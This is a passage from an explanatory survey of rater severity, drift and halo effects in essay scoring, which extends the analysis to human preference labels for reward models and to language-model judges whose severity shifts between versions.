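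The texts a rater has just read can also affect the next score. An average essay may look better after a poor one, which researchers call a contrast effect. In 1984, Hughes and Keeling tried to remove the effect by giving raters model essays to refer to, but according to Park this didn't work. The study of filmed clinical performances found no contrast effect.

Even where contrast effects exist, they don't necessarily cause drift. If essays arrive in random order, an essay is as likely to follow a weak one in the fourth week as in the first, so the effect adds noise but no trend. If they arrive school by school, a rater may spend a whole day on strong essays and become harsher as a result.

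Learning the rubric is a better explanation for early drift. The Bristol results fit it well, because the new raters started further from the experts' marks and moved further towards them. Casabianca and colleagues also found the largest changes in raters' first days. But the Bristol checks existed to weed out poor raters, so the group that reached the fifth check may have looked better partly because the worst had gone.

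Hoskens and Wilson set out to test whether feedback from supervisors makes raters more alike in severity. They gave severity estimates to table leaders, who each supervise a group of raters, and the leaders interpreted the estimates and passed the feedback on. The raters did move towards the mean, but the planned comparison with a control condition failed, which the researchers attributed to contamination among the table leaders. It is therefore unknown whether the raters would have converged without the feedback.

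Park describes an earlier experiment in which Wilson and Case gave raters feedback based on half-day estimates of their severity. Significant drift remained, and the feedback helped some raters more than others. Feedback can also spread a table leader's misunderstanding of the rubric to the whole table, and agreement within that table will then improve. Neither study could measure this risk.

### Corrections that go out of date

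If raters drift, a programme can't estimate their severity once and keep using the figure. Suppose a rater is 0.5 points too harsh in January, and the programme starts adding 0.5 to that rater's scores. By June the rater is only 0.1 points too harsh. The corrected scores are now 0.4 points too high, whereas the raw scores would have been only 0.1 too low. The correction made scores less accurate once the rater's severity fell below 0.25, half its original value.

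The same logic applies to a whole pool. Let severities have the same variance σ² on both occasions, and let r be the correlation between raters' old and new severities. Without any correction, the error variance due to severity is σ². Subtracting each rater's old severity leaves

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

which is smaller than σ² only if r is above 0.5. With r at 0.8 the correction removes 60 percent of the variance. With r at 0.3 it makes the variance 40 percent larger. A programme that knew r could apply only that fraction of each correction, which would leave σ²(1 − r²) and so never make things worse on average. It would have to measure the raters again to find out what r was.

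In *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) studied a clinical-skills examination for American medical licensing. They found that corrections based on raters' earlier severity lost much of their usefulness over months and in some cases became counterproductive. Park puts the useful life of these corrections at one to two months and says they fail by five or six. Those figures come from ratings of clinical skills, and essay raters could drift faster or more slowly.

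The alternative is to let severity change within the model. One option adds a term for each day or session, which captures the average severity of the pool at that time but cannot show which raters moved. Another gives every rater a separate severity for every period, which leaves fewer scores behind each estimate. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links each period to the one before:

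ρ(r, t) ~ N(ρ(r, t − 1), σ_r)

Here ρ(r, t) is the severity of rater r in period t. It follows a normal distribution centred on the same rater's severity in the previous period, with standard deviation σ_r. If σ_r is 0.1, the rater's severity will usually stay within 0.2 of its last value, whereas at 0.5 it could easily move by a whole unit. The model estimates a single σ_r for each rater from the scores, as a measure of how much they drift. The model suits raters who change gradually, as several studies suggest some do.

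If each essay is scored in only one period, none of these models can distinguish a harsher pool of raters from weaker essays, just as the basic model can't compare two raters with no essays in common. Raters who worked in both periods can link the two only if they kept the same standard, which is what is in doubt. The link has to come from essays scored in both periods, because the essays themselves don't change.

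### Rescoring old papers

In trend scoring, a programme has its current raters rescore papers from an earlier test without seeing the original scores, then compares the two sets of scores. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a version for an American state's reading and writing tests, in which rescored papers from the first year helped put the second year's results on the same scale. If the raters' standards have changed too much, a programme may have to treat the old question as a new one or drop it from the comparison between years.

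Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the obvious test for drift, a paired t-test, can give almost any result, depending on which papers the programme selects for rescoring. The test subtracts each paper's old score from its new one and checks whether the average difference is zero.

Their example has two score levels, 1 and 2, and 100 rescored papers. In every version, the later raters give a 1 to half of the papers that originally scored 1 and a 2 to the other half, and they split the papers that originally scored 2 the same way. The versions differ only in how many papers originally received each score.

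| Papers originally scored 1 | Papers originally scored 2 | Original average | New average | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No drift |
| 10 | 90 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Raters are harsher |
| 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Raters are more lenient |

Subtracting the new average from the original gives differences of 0, 0.4 and −0.3. The last two are far from marginal, with t-statistics of 6.83 and −4.66, when anything beyond about 2 in either direction normally counts as significant. (The row and column labels in the published table appear to be swapped, since the arithmetic only works if the rows hold the original scores.)

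Raters who effectively score at random are an extreme example, but the same problem occurs with good raters. Suppose a fifth of all papers deserve a 2, the rest deserve a 1, and raters are right nine times out of ten. Out of every 100 papers, 26 will receive a 2, of which 18 deserve it and 8 deserve a 1. The programme then picks 50 papers that scored 1 and 50 that scored 2, and gives them to equally accurate new raters.

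About 17 of the 2s will fall to a 1, because many of them were lucky the first time. Only about 6 of the 1s will rise. The average will fall by 0.11 points, and a paired t-test will give a statistic of about 2.4, so the programme would conclude that its raters had become harsher even though nothing had changed.

The problem is regression to the mean. Papers chosen for their high scores are more likely to have scores that chance made too high, so their scores tend to fall when raters score them again. If the sample matches the original distribution of scores, the scores that were too high and too low by chance balance out, and the paired test works properly. In this example, a matching sample would have 74 papers with a 1 and 26 with a 2.

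If very few papers earned the top score, a sample drawn in proportion to the original scores will contain almost none of them, and supervisors won't be able to tell whether raters are misapplying that level. NAEP therefore chooses some papers this way and adds others from the rare score levels.

### A test that allows for the choice of papers

Donoghue and Sgammato, building on work by Donoghue and Eckerly, recommend comparing the new scores with a different set of old ones. Many programmes have a second rater score some papers at the time of the original test, to monitor agreement. Those second scores show how much regression to expect when standards haven't changed.

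The test begins with all the papers to which the original first rater gave some score k. It compares the average score that second raters gave such papers at the time with the average that the new raters give them now. In the example above, papers that originally scored 2 would have kept their 2 about 65 percent of the time with a second rater in the original session, and they keep it 65 percent of the time with the new raters. The difference is zero, as it should be. The analyst repeats the comparison at every score level and combines the results:

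E = Σ w_k · d_k / √(Σ w_k² · s_k²)

where d_k is the difference between the two averages at level k, s_k is the standard error of that difference, and w_k is how common the score was in the original test. If nothing has changed, E behaves like a standard normal variable, so values beyond about 2 in either direction suggest drift.

Donoghue and Sgammato compared the paired t-test and the combined test in a simulation of 78,750 combinations of conditions, each run 1,000 times. The paired t-test gave far too many false alarms whenever the programme had picked equal numbers of papers at each level, and usually gave too many with a mixture like NAEP's. The combined test gave a false alarm about 2 percent of the time however the papers were chosen. It detected real changes in scoring 79 percent of the time, averaged over all the conditions that had them, but much less often when the shifts were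 small and there were only 50 papers.

The same problem arises when human scores are compared with an engine's, or an engine's scores with those of its updated version, on papers chosen by their original score. The remedy also requires a second rater to have scored some of the original papers, because otherwise the programme has nothing to compare the new scores with.

E is designed to detect a pool of raters that has become harsher or more lenient, and it can miss a change of criteria. If raters have begun to reward length, some papers that earned top scores for their argument will score lower and some long, weak ones will score higher. The differences at the top and bottom of the scale then have opposite signs and can cancel when added. Donoghue and Sgammato also tested a version that squares the result at each level before adding, which prevents the cancellation. This version gave somewhat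 too many false alarms in 5 of the 3,150 conditions in which nothing had changed.

Even the squared version can only show that the scores have moved. To learn what the raters now reward, someone has to reread the papers whose scores rose and those whose scores fell, and work out what each group has in common.

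## Severity and drift in the labels used for language models

Most raters for reward models compare responses instead of scoring them, so it matters less if they become harsher over time than if they come to prefer longer answers.

### What a comparison cancels

Suppose a rater's impression of a text is

u = θ − ρ + w · f

where θ is the text's quality and ρ is the rater's severity, as before. The new terms are f, the amount of some surface feature such as length, and w, the credit this rater gives for each unit of it. If one rater compares responses a and b, the choice depends on the difference between the two impressions:

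u(a) − u(b) = θ(a) − θ(b) + w · (f(a) − f(b))

When a rater compares two responses, severity lowers both impressions equally, so it cancels, even if the rater has become harsher since last month. The term with w remains whenever one response has more of the feature than the other.

Suppose the two responses are equally good, but a is one unit longer. When w, the rater's weight on length, is 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 0.55 chance that the rater picks a. If w drifts to 0.6, the chance rises to 0.65. In a training set with equal numbers of such pairs from before and after the drift, the longer response would win about 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on this set would learn a length weight of about 0.4, which matches neither the rater's old standard nor the new one.

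Some researchers in educational measurement recommend comparisons for essays too, a method called comparative judgement. *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 and cites evidence that its results are highly reliable. The main obstacle is the number of comparisons, since 100 essays make 4,950 possible pairs. Reliability can also be high even when w is large, if all the raters share it.

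Severity cancels only if the same rater judges both responses. Some developers collect separate scores and then form pairs, labeling the higher-scored response as preferred. If rater 1 scored a and rater 2 scored b, the difference also contains −(ρ₁ − ρ₂). Suppose a is better by 0.5, which would give it a 0.62 chance of winning if the raters were equally severe. If a's rater is harsher by 1, the chance falls to 0.38, so the pair will probably have the wrong label.

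Random assignment removes most of this problem. If the harsher rater is equally likely to receive either response, the better response wins 60 percent of the time on average, only slightly less than 62 percent. The problem is much worse if one group of raters scores the old model's responses and a harsher group scores the new model's.

Rater drift can also look like progress in the models. Developers often label each new model's responses in a later batch, so a rise in average scores could mean that the model improved or that the raters became more lenient. Comparing responses in pairs avoids that ambiguity, but the results still depend on w, the weight raters give to length. For example, three successive models could be equal in quality, with each giving responses one unit longer than the one before. In January, raters with a w of 0.2 prefer the second model to the first 55 percent of the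 time. By June, their w has risen to 0.6, and they prefer the third to the second 65 percent of the time. The developer would wrongly conclude that progress had sped up. Having raters label some of January's pairs again in June would expose the drift, much as trend scoring does for essays.

### Severity in ratings of model output

Raters who score model outputs individually differ in severity, as essay raters do. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to ratings from OpenAI's early work on training models to summarise text. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on 7-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, producing 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models trained on human feedback, models trained only on examples,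 and human writers. OpenAI used these ratings to evaluate the systems, not to train the reward model.

Agreement among the summary raters was poor to moderate, with a QWK of 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for accuracy. This is partly because most raters gave many 7s, and QWK tends to be lower when scores vary little. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5 percent of the time, almost the same rate as ACT's essay raters, whose QWK was 0.83. But the summary raters also had larger disagreements. They were within one point of each other only 77 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for ACT's raters.

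Three raters were consistently lenient and three were relatively severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale, a tendency called centrality. By raw average score, the top three trained systems were T5, a model trained on example summaries, and a model trained with human feedback, in that order. After adjustment for severity and centrality, two human-feedback models ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

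That reordering is weaker evidence than it looks. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they took, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by about the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each system separately because they could not estimate a version that included the systems as a facet. The new ranking therefore depends on 19 separate scales being comparable. A simpler model with no rater terms had already moved one human-feedback model from third to second, so rater severity can't explain the whole change. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept.

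Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, provide a clearer case in which a change of raters hid an improvement. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. Reviewer A worked on every batch and reviewer B joined in late May, which gave the researchers the overlap they needed to separate the reviewers from the agent. (The third reviewer scored part of one batch.)

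A recording's batch explained 1.4 percent of the variation in scores. Batch and reviewer together explained 16.2 percent, so who scored an interview predicted its score far better than when it took place. B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's on the same batches. From early May to 10 August, the adjusted average rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because B's arrival cancelled most of the gain.

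The difference in severity between B and A varied by criterion, so subtracting a single number from B's scores would not have corrected all of them. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on latency, where a reviewer has to decide how long a pause is too long, but the two agreed closely on whether the video had frozen. B also reported fewer critical failures than A, despite being harsher overall.

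The gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches. Chance would not readily explain that much variation, which suggests that at least one reviewer drifted. The agent improved similarly on A's scores alone, so B's severity cannot have created the trend. But the data would look the same if both reviewers had become more lenient together. Zhang and Esposito have some outside evidence against that explanation, since support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

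### Correcting each rater separately

If a developer knows who gave each rating, it can estimate a correction for each person. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tests such a method on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the responses from 0 to 100. Raj first trains one reward model on everybody's preferences, then fits a line for each rater:

score = α · r + β

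Here r is the reward model's output, β is how high the person tends to score, and α is how strongly the person's scores respond to differences in reward. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each person's α and β towards the average for all raters. The person's own estimate has weight τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty in that estimate. If τ² and V are equal, the result is halfway between the person's own estimate and the average.

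Across 1,394 raters, the method reduced the typical error in predicting a held-out score from 25.5 points to 23.3, an improvement of 8.58 percent. Most of the gain came from correcting the offset β, which measures how generously a rater scores. Correcting only the offsets improved predictions by 7.46 percent, and correcting only the slopes improved them by 0.74 percent.

The correction left the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response unchanged at 68.34 percent. Raj proves that this had to happen, because adding a constant to a person's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes which of two responses scores higher. This is the cancellation argument in practice, and it means that correcting severity can't repair a reward model that ranks responses wrongly. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, the correction improved predictions by 0.47 percent,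 far below the 17.96 percent expected from Raj's formula. Raj attributes the shortfall to statistical assumptions that don't suit that kind of data.

β also may not reflect severity alone. PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so two raters seldom scored the same text. A rater could have a low β because they were harsh, or because they asked difficult questions and received poor answers that the reward model overrated.

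Raj also fitted the corrections to the earliest 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest. The improvement was 7.55 percent, a little less than with a random split, so people's scoring habits apparently lasted for as long as they took part. This is mild evidence against rapid drift in severity. The test does not measure changes in w, because a change in a person's taste for length would not appear in α or β.

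### How much is known about drift in preference pairs

There is almost no direct evidence on whether raters drift while labelling preference pairs. Measuring drift requires the same people to judge the same pairs at different times, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the more widely used datasets rarely contain such repeated judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nonetheless lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

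Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give the most developed account of how drift might arise, but they present no data. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they suggest that stressful working conditions could gradually make raters favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They draw on reports about content moderators, who often work for the same contractors as preference raters, and acknowledge that there is little public evidence about preference raters themselves.

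If a fraction f of labels come from raters whose chance of choosing a certain kind of response has risen by δ, the overall chance rises by f · δ, whatever the cause of the drift. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, a response of that kind that should win half the time wins 53 percent of the time. A reward model that fits the labels exactly adds 0.12 to that response's reward, however many labels are collected.

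Shared working conditions also make a large dataset less informative than it seems. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the actual correlation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of publicly available models, but testing their most direct prediction, that a rater's preferences change with accumulated exposure to distressing material, requires records that only developers and their contractors hold.

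*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether raters repeat their own judgments. After three days, ten people compared 75 pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0 percent of the time. This rate was 73.9 percent when they had originally called one response much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. Some of the other answers may have been ties, which were allowed, rather than reversals.

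By comparison, three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), and different experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but a developer who attributes all disagreement between raters to differences in taste is probably overlooking how often the same person would choose differently on another day.

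Judgments can be inconsistent without drift. If half of the changed choices moved towards the longer response and half towards the shorter one, w would not change. Even if the repeated pairs had been sorted by length, there were too few of them to show whether w had drifted. If a third of all choices would change even without drift, and w drifts from 0.2 to 0.6, a developer would need roughly 250 repeated pairs, all of equal quality and with a one-unit difference in length, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drift.

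Studies of other labelling tasks suggest that the stability of ratings depends on what raters are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, and every new rating was within one point of the original. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality.

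*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical antithesis in research papers, includes a test for drift. Two annotators labelled examples in random order, with 80 of them secretly repeated. One annotator labelled 5.6 percent of the examples from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second. There was no trend within either batch, so the change apparently happened between working days. Among that annotator's repeated examples, two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is far too few to confirm a shift on their own.

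Raters may also become less careful. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three annotators labelling the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and their agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. If a rater comparing pairs of responses began choosing the left-hand one out of habit, randomising the order would turn the habit into noise, which would weaken what the reward model learns from those labels without favouring any particular kind of response.

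### When inconsistent raters also judge differently

Removing inconsistent raters can change the conclusions drawn from the remaining labels. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

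In PluriHarms, raters in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the others. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings are biased towards permissiveness and can't be treated as random noise that averages out.

Another possible explanation is that the consistency filter may partly select people who rate everything as harmful, since someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The 18.6 percent figure shows how much the verdicts depend on the choice of raters, but it doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Raters also scored each prompt separately, so their severity does not cancel out, and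 the study did not track whether their ratings shifted in a consistent direction over time.

### Model judges as raters

Developers increasingly use model judges, language models that score or compare texts in place of people. Researchers can study these judges much more thoroughly than human raters, because a model can score every text several times at little cost. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers each score 977 practice essays three times. The essays were written for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection with two trained human raters per essay. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, and model usage cost about $460 in total.

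The judges' average scores on the Brazilian essays spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). All 12 judges' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed how much the judges differed in severity. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters, so it's uncertain how severe those raters were, but this doesn't affect the 219-point spread between judges.

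On each of the four sets of English essays, the two trained human raters' averages differed by 1 percent of the score range or less, while the 11 model judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent. Comparing 11 judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of a larger group are further apart. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

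A judge's severity also depends on its instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order from harshest to most lenient, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Rewording the English rubric changed the order more, and the correlation was 0.56. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found a related effect in nine models that answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models less likely to label comments hateful, and the change was statistically significant for the four least capable.

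Sachdeva and Boudol could place the models on a scale that people had already calibrated, because each of the 70 comments in that part of the study had more than 200 human ratings. All nine models were more inclined than the median person to see signs of hatefulness. Most of Sunkavalli's judges were likewise harsher than the human reference on essays. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less inclined to label comments hateful (r = 0.52).

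The nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but were usually more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. Their thresholds also varied with the group a comment targeted. One correction per model would therefore not be enough here either.

### When a judge is replaced by a new version

Human raters usually drift gradually, but a model judge can change suddenly when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays, and in every pair the two models differed in severity by more than chance could explain.

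| Change of judge | Change in average score | QWK with human scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32, 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38, 0.38 |

The changes go in both directions, even within one family, so a developer can't predict the next one from the last. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, though Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change. A developer who checks agreement can therefore notice that a new version scores differently, but won't learn whether the judge has become harsher or by how much.

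Sunkavalli tested a more direct check by having the old and new versions score the same 20 essays and comparing the averages. This detected each of the four larger changes at least 86 percent of the time. Reliably detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. The check requires either access to the old version or scores it has already given those essays. Sonnet 4 became inaccessible partway through the study, before it had scored the English essays.

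A developer can also correct a judge with essays that people have already scored. Without correction, the judges' typical error on the Brazilian essays was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average error on 10 human-scored essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. Fitting a line instead of a constant reduced it to 154, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A more flexible correction that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178. Most of the remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, which no adjustment to the average can remove.

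With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the original Nova Lite scores. A correction based on 100 essays cut this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent then passed despite failing on their human scores. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge doesn't solve the problem, because they share the same errors.

If a model judge compares two responses at once, its severity cancels just as a person's does, but replacing the judge may still change which response wins. In Sunkavalli's version tests, some essays' scores changed more than others. The changes had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions, whereas random variation between repeated scores would produce about 35 for a typical judge. Some essays must therefore have moved past others in the ranking. The 20-essay check tracks only the average, so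 a developer who changes judges partway through labelling preference pairs should also have both judges compare some of the same pairs, then look at what the responses that only the new judge prefers have in common.

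## Halo effects across scoring criteria

A rubric with several criteria assumes that a rater can judge one quality of a text without being swayed by the others. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found evidence against this assumption in officers' ratings of soldiers, which scored physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately. *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that in one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character.

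Thorndike thought the correlations between officers' ratings of cadets on different traits were too high and too similar. A clever cadet may well make a better leader, but intelligence has little to do with physique, so those two ratings should have been almost unrelated. He concluded that the officers thought of each man as generally good or generally poor and let that feeling influence every rating, an effect he called a halo.

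### True and illusory halo

People who organize an argument well often have a good vocabulary too, so their scores on these criteria tend to correlate. Specialists call this correlation true halo. Illusory halo is the additional correlation that the rater introduces. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) lists three ways it can arise. A rater may score every criterion to match a general impression, may let one conspicuous feature such as handwriting dominate the scores, or may not understand how the criteria differ.

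A raw correlation between criteria can't separate the two kinds of halo. Suppose a rater's scores on two criteria are

s₁ = q₁ + g and s₂ = q₂ + g

where q₁ and q₂ are the text's real qualities and g is the credit or blame that the rater spreads over both criteria. Let each quality have a variance of 1, let r be the correlation between them, and let g have variance v and be unrelated to either. Then

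correlation of s₁ and s₂ = (r + v) / (1 + v)

Scores on two criteria can correlate at 0.6 either because the qualities themselves correlate at 0.6 and the rater has no halo, or because the qualities correlate at only 0.2 and the same halo adds as much variance to each score as the quality does.

Random error lowers correlations. If r is 0.6, there is no halo, and each score has an error variance of 1, the correlation between scores falls to 0.3. This may be why several studies found lower correlations in the ratings than in the true qualities, a pattern noted in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990). The correlations in ratings may also respond only weakly to differences in the true correlations. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes whose true correlations varied widely, and only extreme differences reliably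 changed the correlations in their ratings.

### Giving each criterion to a different rater

One way to isolate illusory halo is to compare scores from raters who judge every criterion with scores from raters who judge only one. A rater who scores only organization cannot carry an impression over to the spelling score. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, made this comparison on 2,000 explanatory essays by American seventh-graders. Four groups of 40 raters each scored one criterion, and a fifth group of 40 scored all four. Two raters from each group read every essay, and the researchers added their scores.

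| Criteria | Correlation, different raters | Correlation, same raters |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organization and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organization and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The conventions criterion covers spelling, punctuation and grammar. Every correlation between criteria was 0.12 to 0.17 higher when the same raters scored all four. Those raters also agreed with one another slightly less on each criterion, which on its own should have lowered the correlations.

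Lai and colleagues could not assign raters to groups at random. The groups worked at two sites and differed in age. Of the raters who scored only development, 85 percent were under 60, compared with 40 percent of those who scored everything. But the groups reached similar levels of agreement with experts during training, and age seems unlikely to explain why all six correlations rose.

The correlations in the middle column may also include some halo. Someone who scores only organization still sees the spelling, and if poor spelling makes every rater think less of an essay, scores from different people will share that bias. Lai and colleagues found signs of a common influence on the scores from separate raters, though they couldn't identify its source. The gap between the columns therefore measures only the extra halo from one person scoring everything, and total halo could be larger.

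True halo was also substantial. Using only scores from separate raters, Lai and colleagues could distinguish at most two qualities, general writing ability and conventions. The estimated correlation between the two was 0.85 after correcting for random error. A programme that reports four scores per essay may therefore be providing roughly two pieces of information, however carefully it assigns its raters.

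A rater's impression of an examinee on one task can also affect the scores the rater gives on other tasks. Bechger, Maris and Hsiao (2007), in *Assessing the Size of Halo-effects in Performance-Based Tests and a Practical Solution*, studied the speaking section of a Dutch state examination for non-native speakers. Two raters each scored all of an examinee's recorded answers. The researchers split the tasks at random into two halves and compared the total scores. The totals for the two halves correlated at about 0.86 when they came from the same rater, but at only 0.71 when they came from different raters.

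Halo makes an examination look more reliable than it is. The estimated reliability of the whole speaking test was 0.92 based on the same-rater correlation, but 0.83 based on different raters. Bechger and colleagues calculated that the test would need to be 2.4 times as long to actually reach 0.92. They then assigned different raters to different tasks for 50 examinees, and the two correlations became almost equal, at 0.807 and 0.813. Apart from chance, this was bound to happen because no rater could carry an impression between tasks, so the trial mainly showed that the arrangement was practical.

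### Changing one feature of the text

An experiment can rule out true halo. Jansen and colleagues (2021) took argumentative essays by learners of English and produced two versions of each that differed only in spelling and punctuation, one with about one error per 100 words and the other with about seven. Trainee teachers then scored the essays on seven four-level scales, six of which were not supposed to depend on spelling.

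| Scale | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.18 | 1.78 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 |
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 |
| Organization of paragraphs | 2.78 | 2.46 |
| Task completion | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Support for arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 |

Scores fell on all six unrelated scales, and only the drop for the introduction and conclusion was small enough to be due to chance. The drop for grammar may not be a halo effect, because the errors included missing full stops, which a rater could reasonably count as bad grammar. The drop of 0.2 of a level for support for arguments is clearer evidence of one, because the arguments were identical.

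In a second experiment, Jansen and colleagues warned some of the 66 participants that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' judgments. The warning reduced the influence of spelling on three of the six scales, including support for arguments, but made no significant difference on the other three. Both experiments used trainee teachers and only a few essays, and experienced raters might do better.

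In *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (2026), Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues used more varied texts and left them unaltered. They had 200 trainee teachers each score four of 34 stories by sixth-graders learning English, using nine criteria. Two trained experts had already scored the stories. For each criterion, the researchers predicted the trainees' scores from the experts' scores on all nine. Ideally, only the experts' score for the same criterion would predict the trainees' score.

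Vocabulary and spelling each influenced scores for seven of the eight other criteria. The trainees' scores for grammatical correctness depended more on spelling (coefficient 0.27) and vocabulary (0.24) than on the experts' scores for grammatical correctness (0.10, not statistically significant). The trainees therefore seem to have relied mostly on things other than grammar, even though their scores for this criterion correlated with the experts' at 0.50, which on its own would suggest moderately good judgment.

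This design depends heavily on the accuracy of the experts' scores. If their grammar scores contain some error, their vocabulary scores may carry extra information about the pupils' real grammar, which the analysis would wrongly count as halo. Trüb and colleagues found no sign of halo in the experts' scores, but it might not have been detectable if the two experts shared the same impressions. The experiments with altered spelling avoid this problem and also show that spelling affects other scores, so the general finding is fairly secure even if the exact coefficients are not.

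### Looking for halo in ordinary scores

Most programmes have neither separate raters for every criterion nor pairs of altered essays, but they can fit a Rasch model to their existing scores and examine the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose the model predicts that a rater will give an essay 3.2 for organization, 3.5 for vocabulary and 2.8 for grammar, and the rater gives it 4 for all three. The residuals are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2. If the rater's residuals usually rise and fall together from essay to essay, a general impression of each essay is probably influencing the rater's scores.

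This requires other raters to have scored the same essays or other work by the same writers. If only one rater has scored a writer's work, the model has to estimate θ, the quality, from that rater's scores alone. If the essay charmed the rater, the estimate of θ will be high, the predicted scores will be high too, and the residuals will look normal. The same happens when all the raters share an impression, because the model includes it in θ.

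Eckes and Jin tried a different model, devised by Jin and Chiu, which sorts raters into two groups. Ordinary raters treat some criteria as harder than others and give lower scores on them. Halo raters treat every criterion as equally difficult, so their scores vary unusually little from one criterion to another. Eckes and Jin applied the model to two sets of essays from the German university-entrance test. It clearly identified no halo raters among the 18 who scored one set on three criteria, and three among the 12 who scored the other set on nine.

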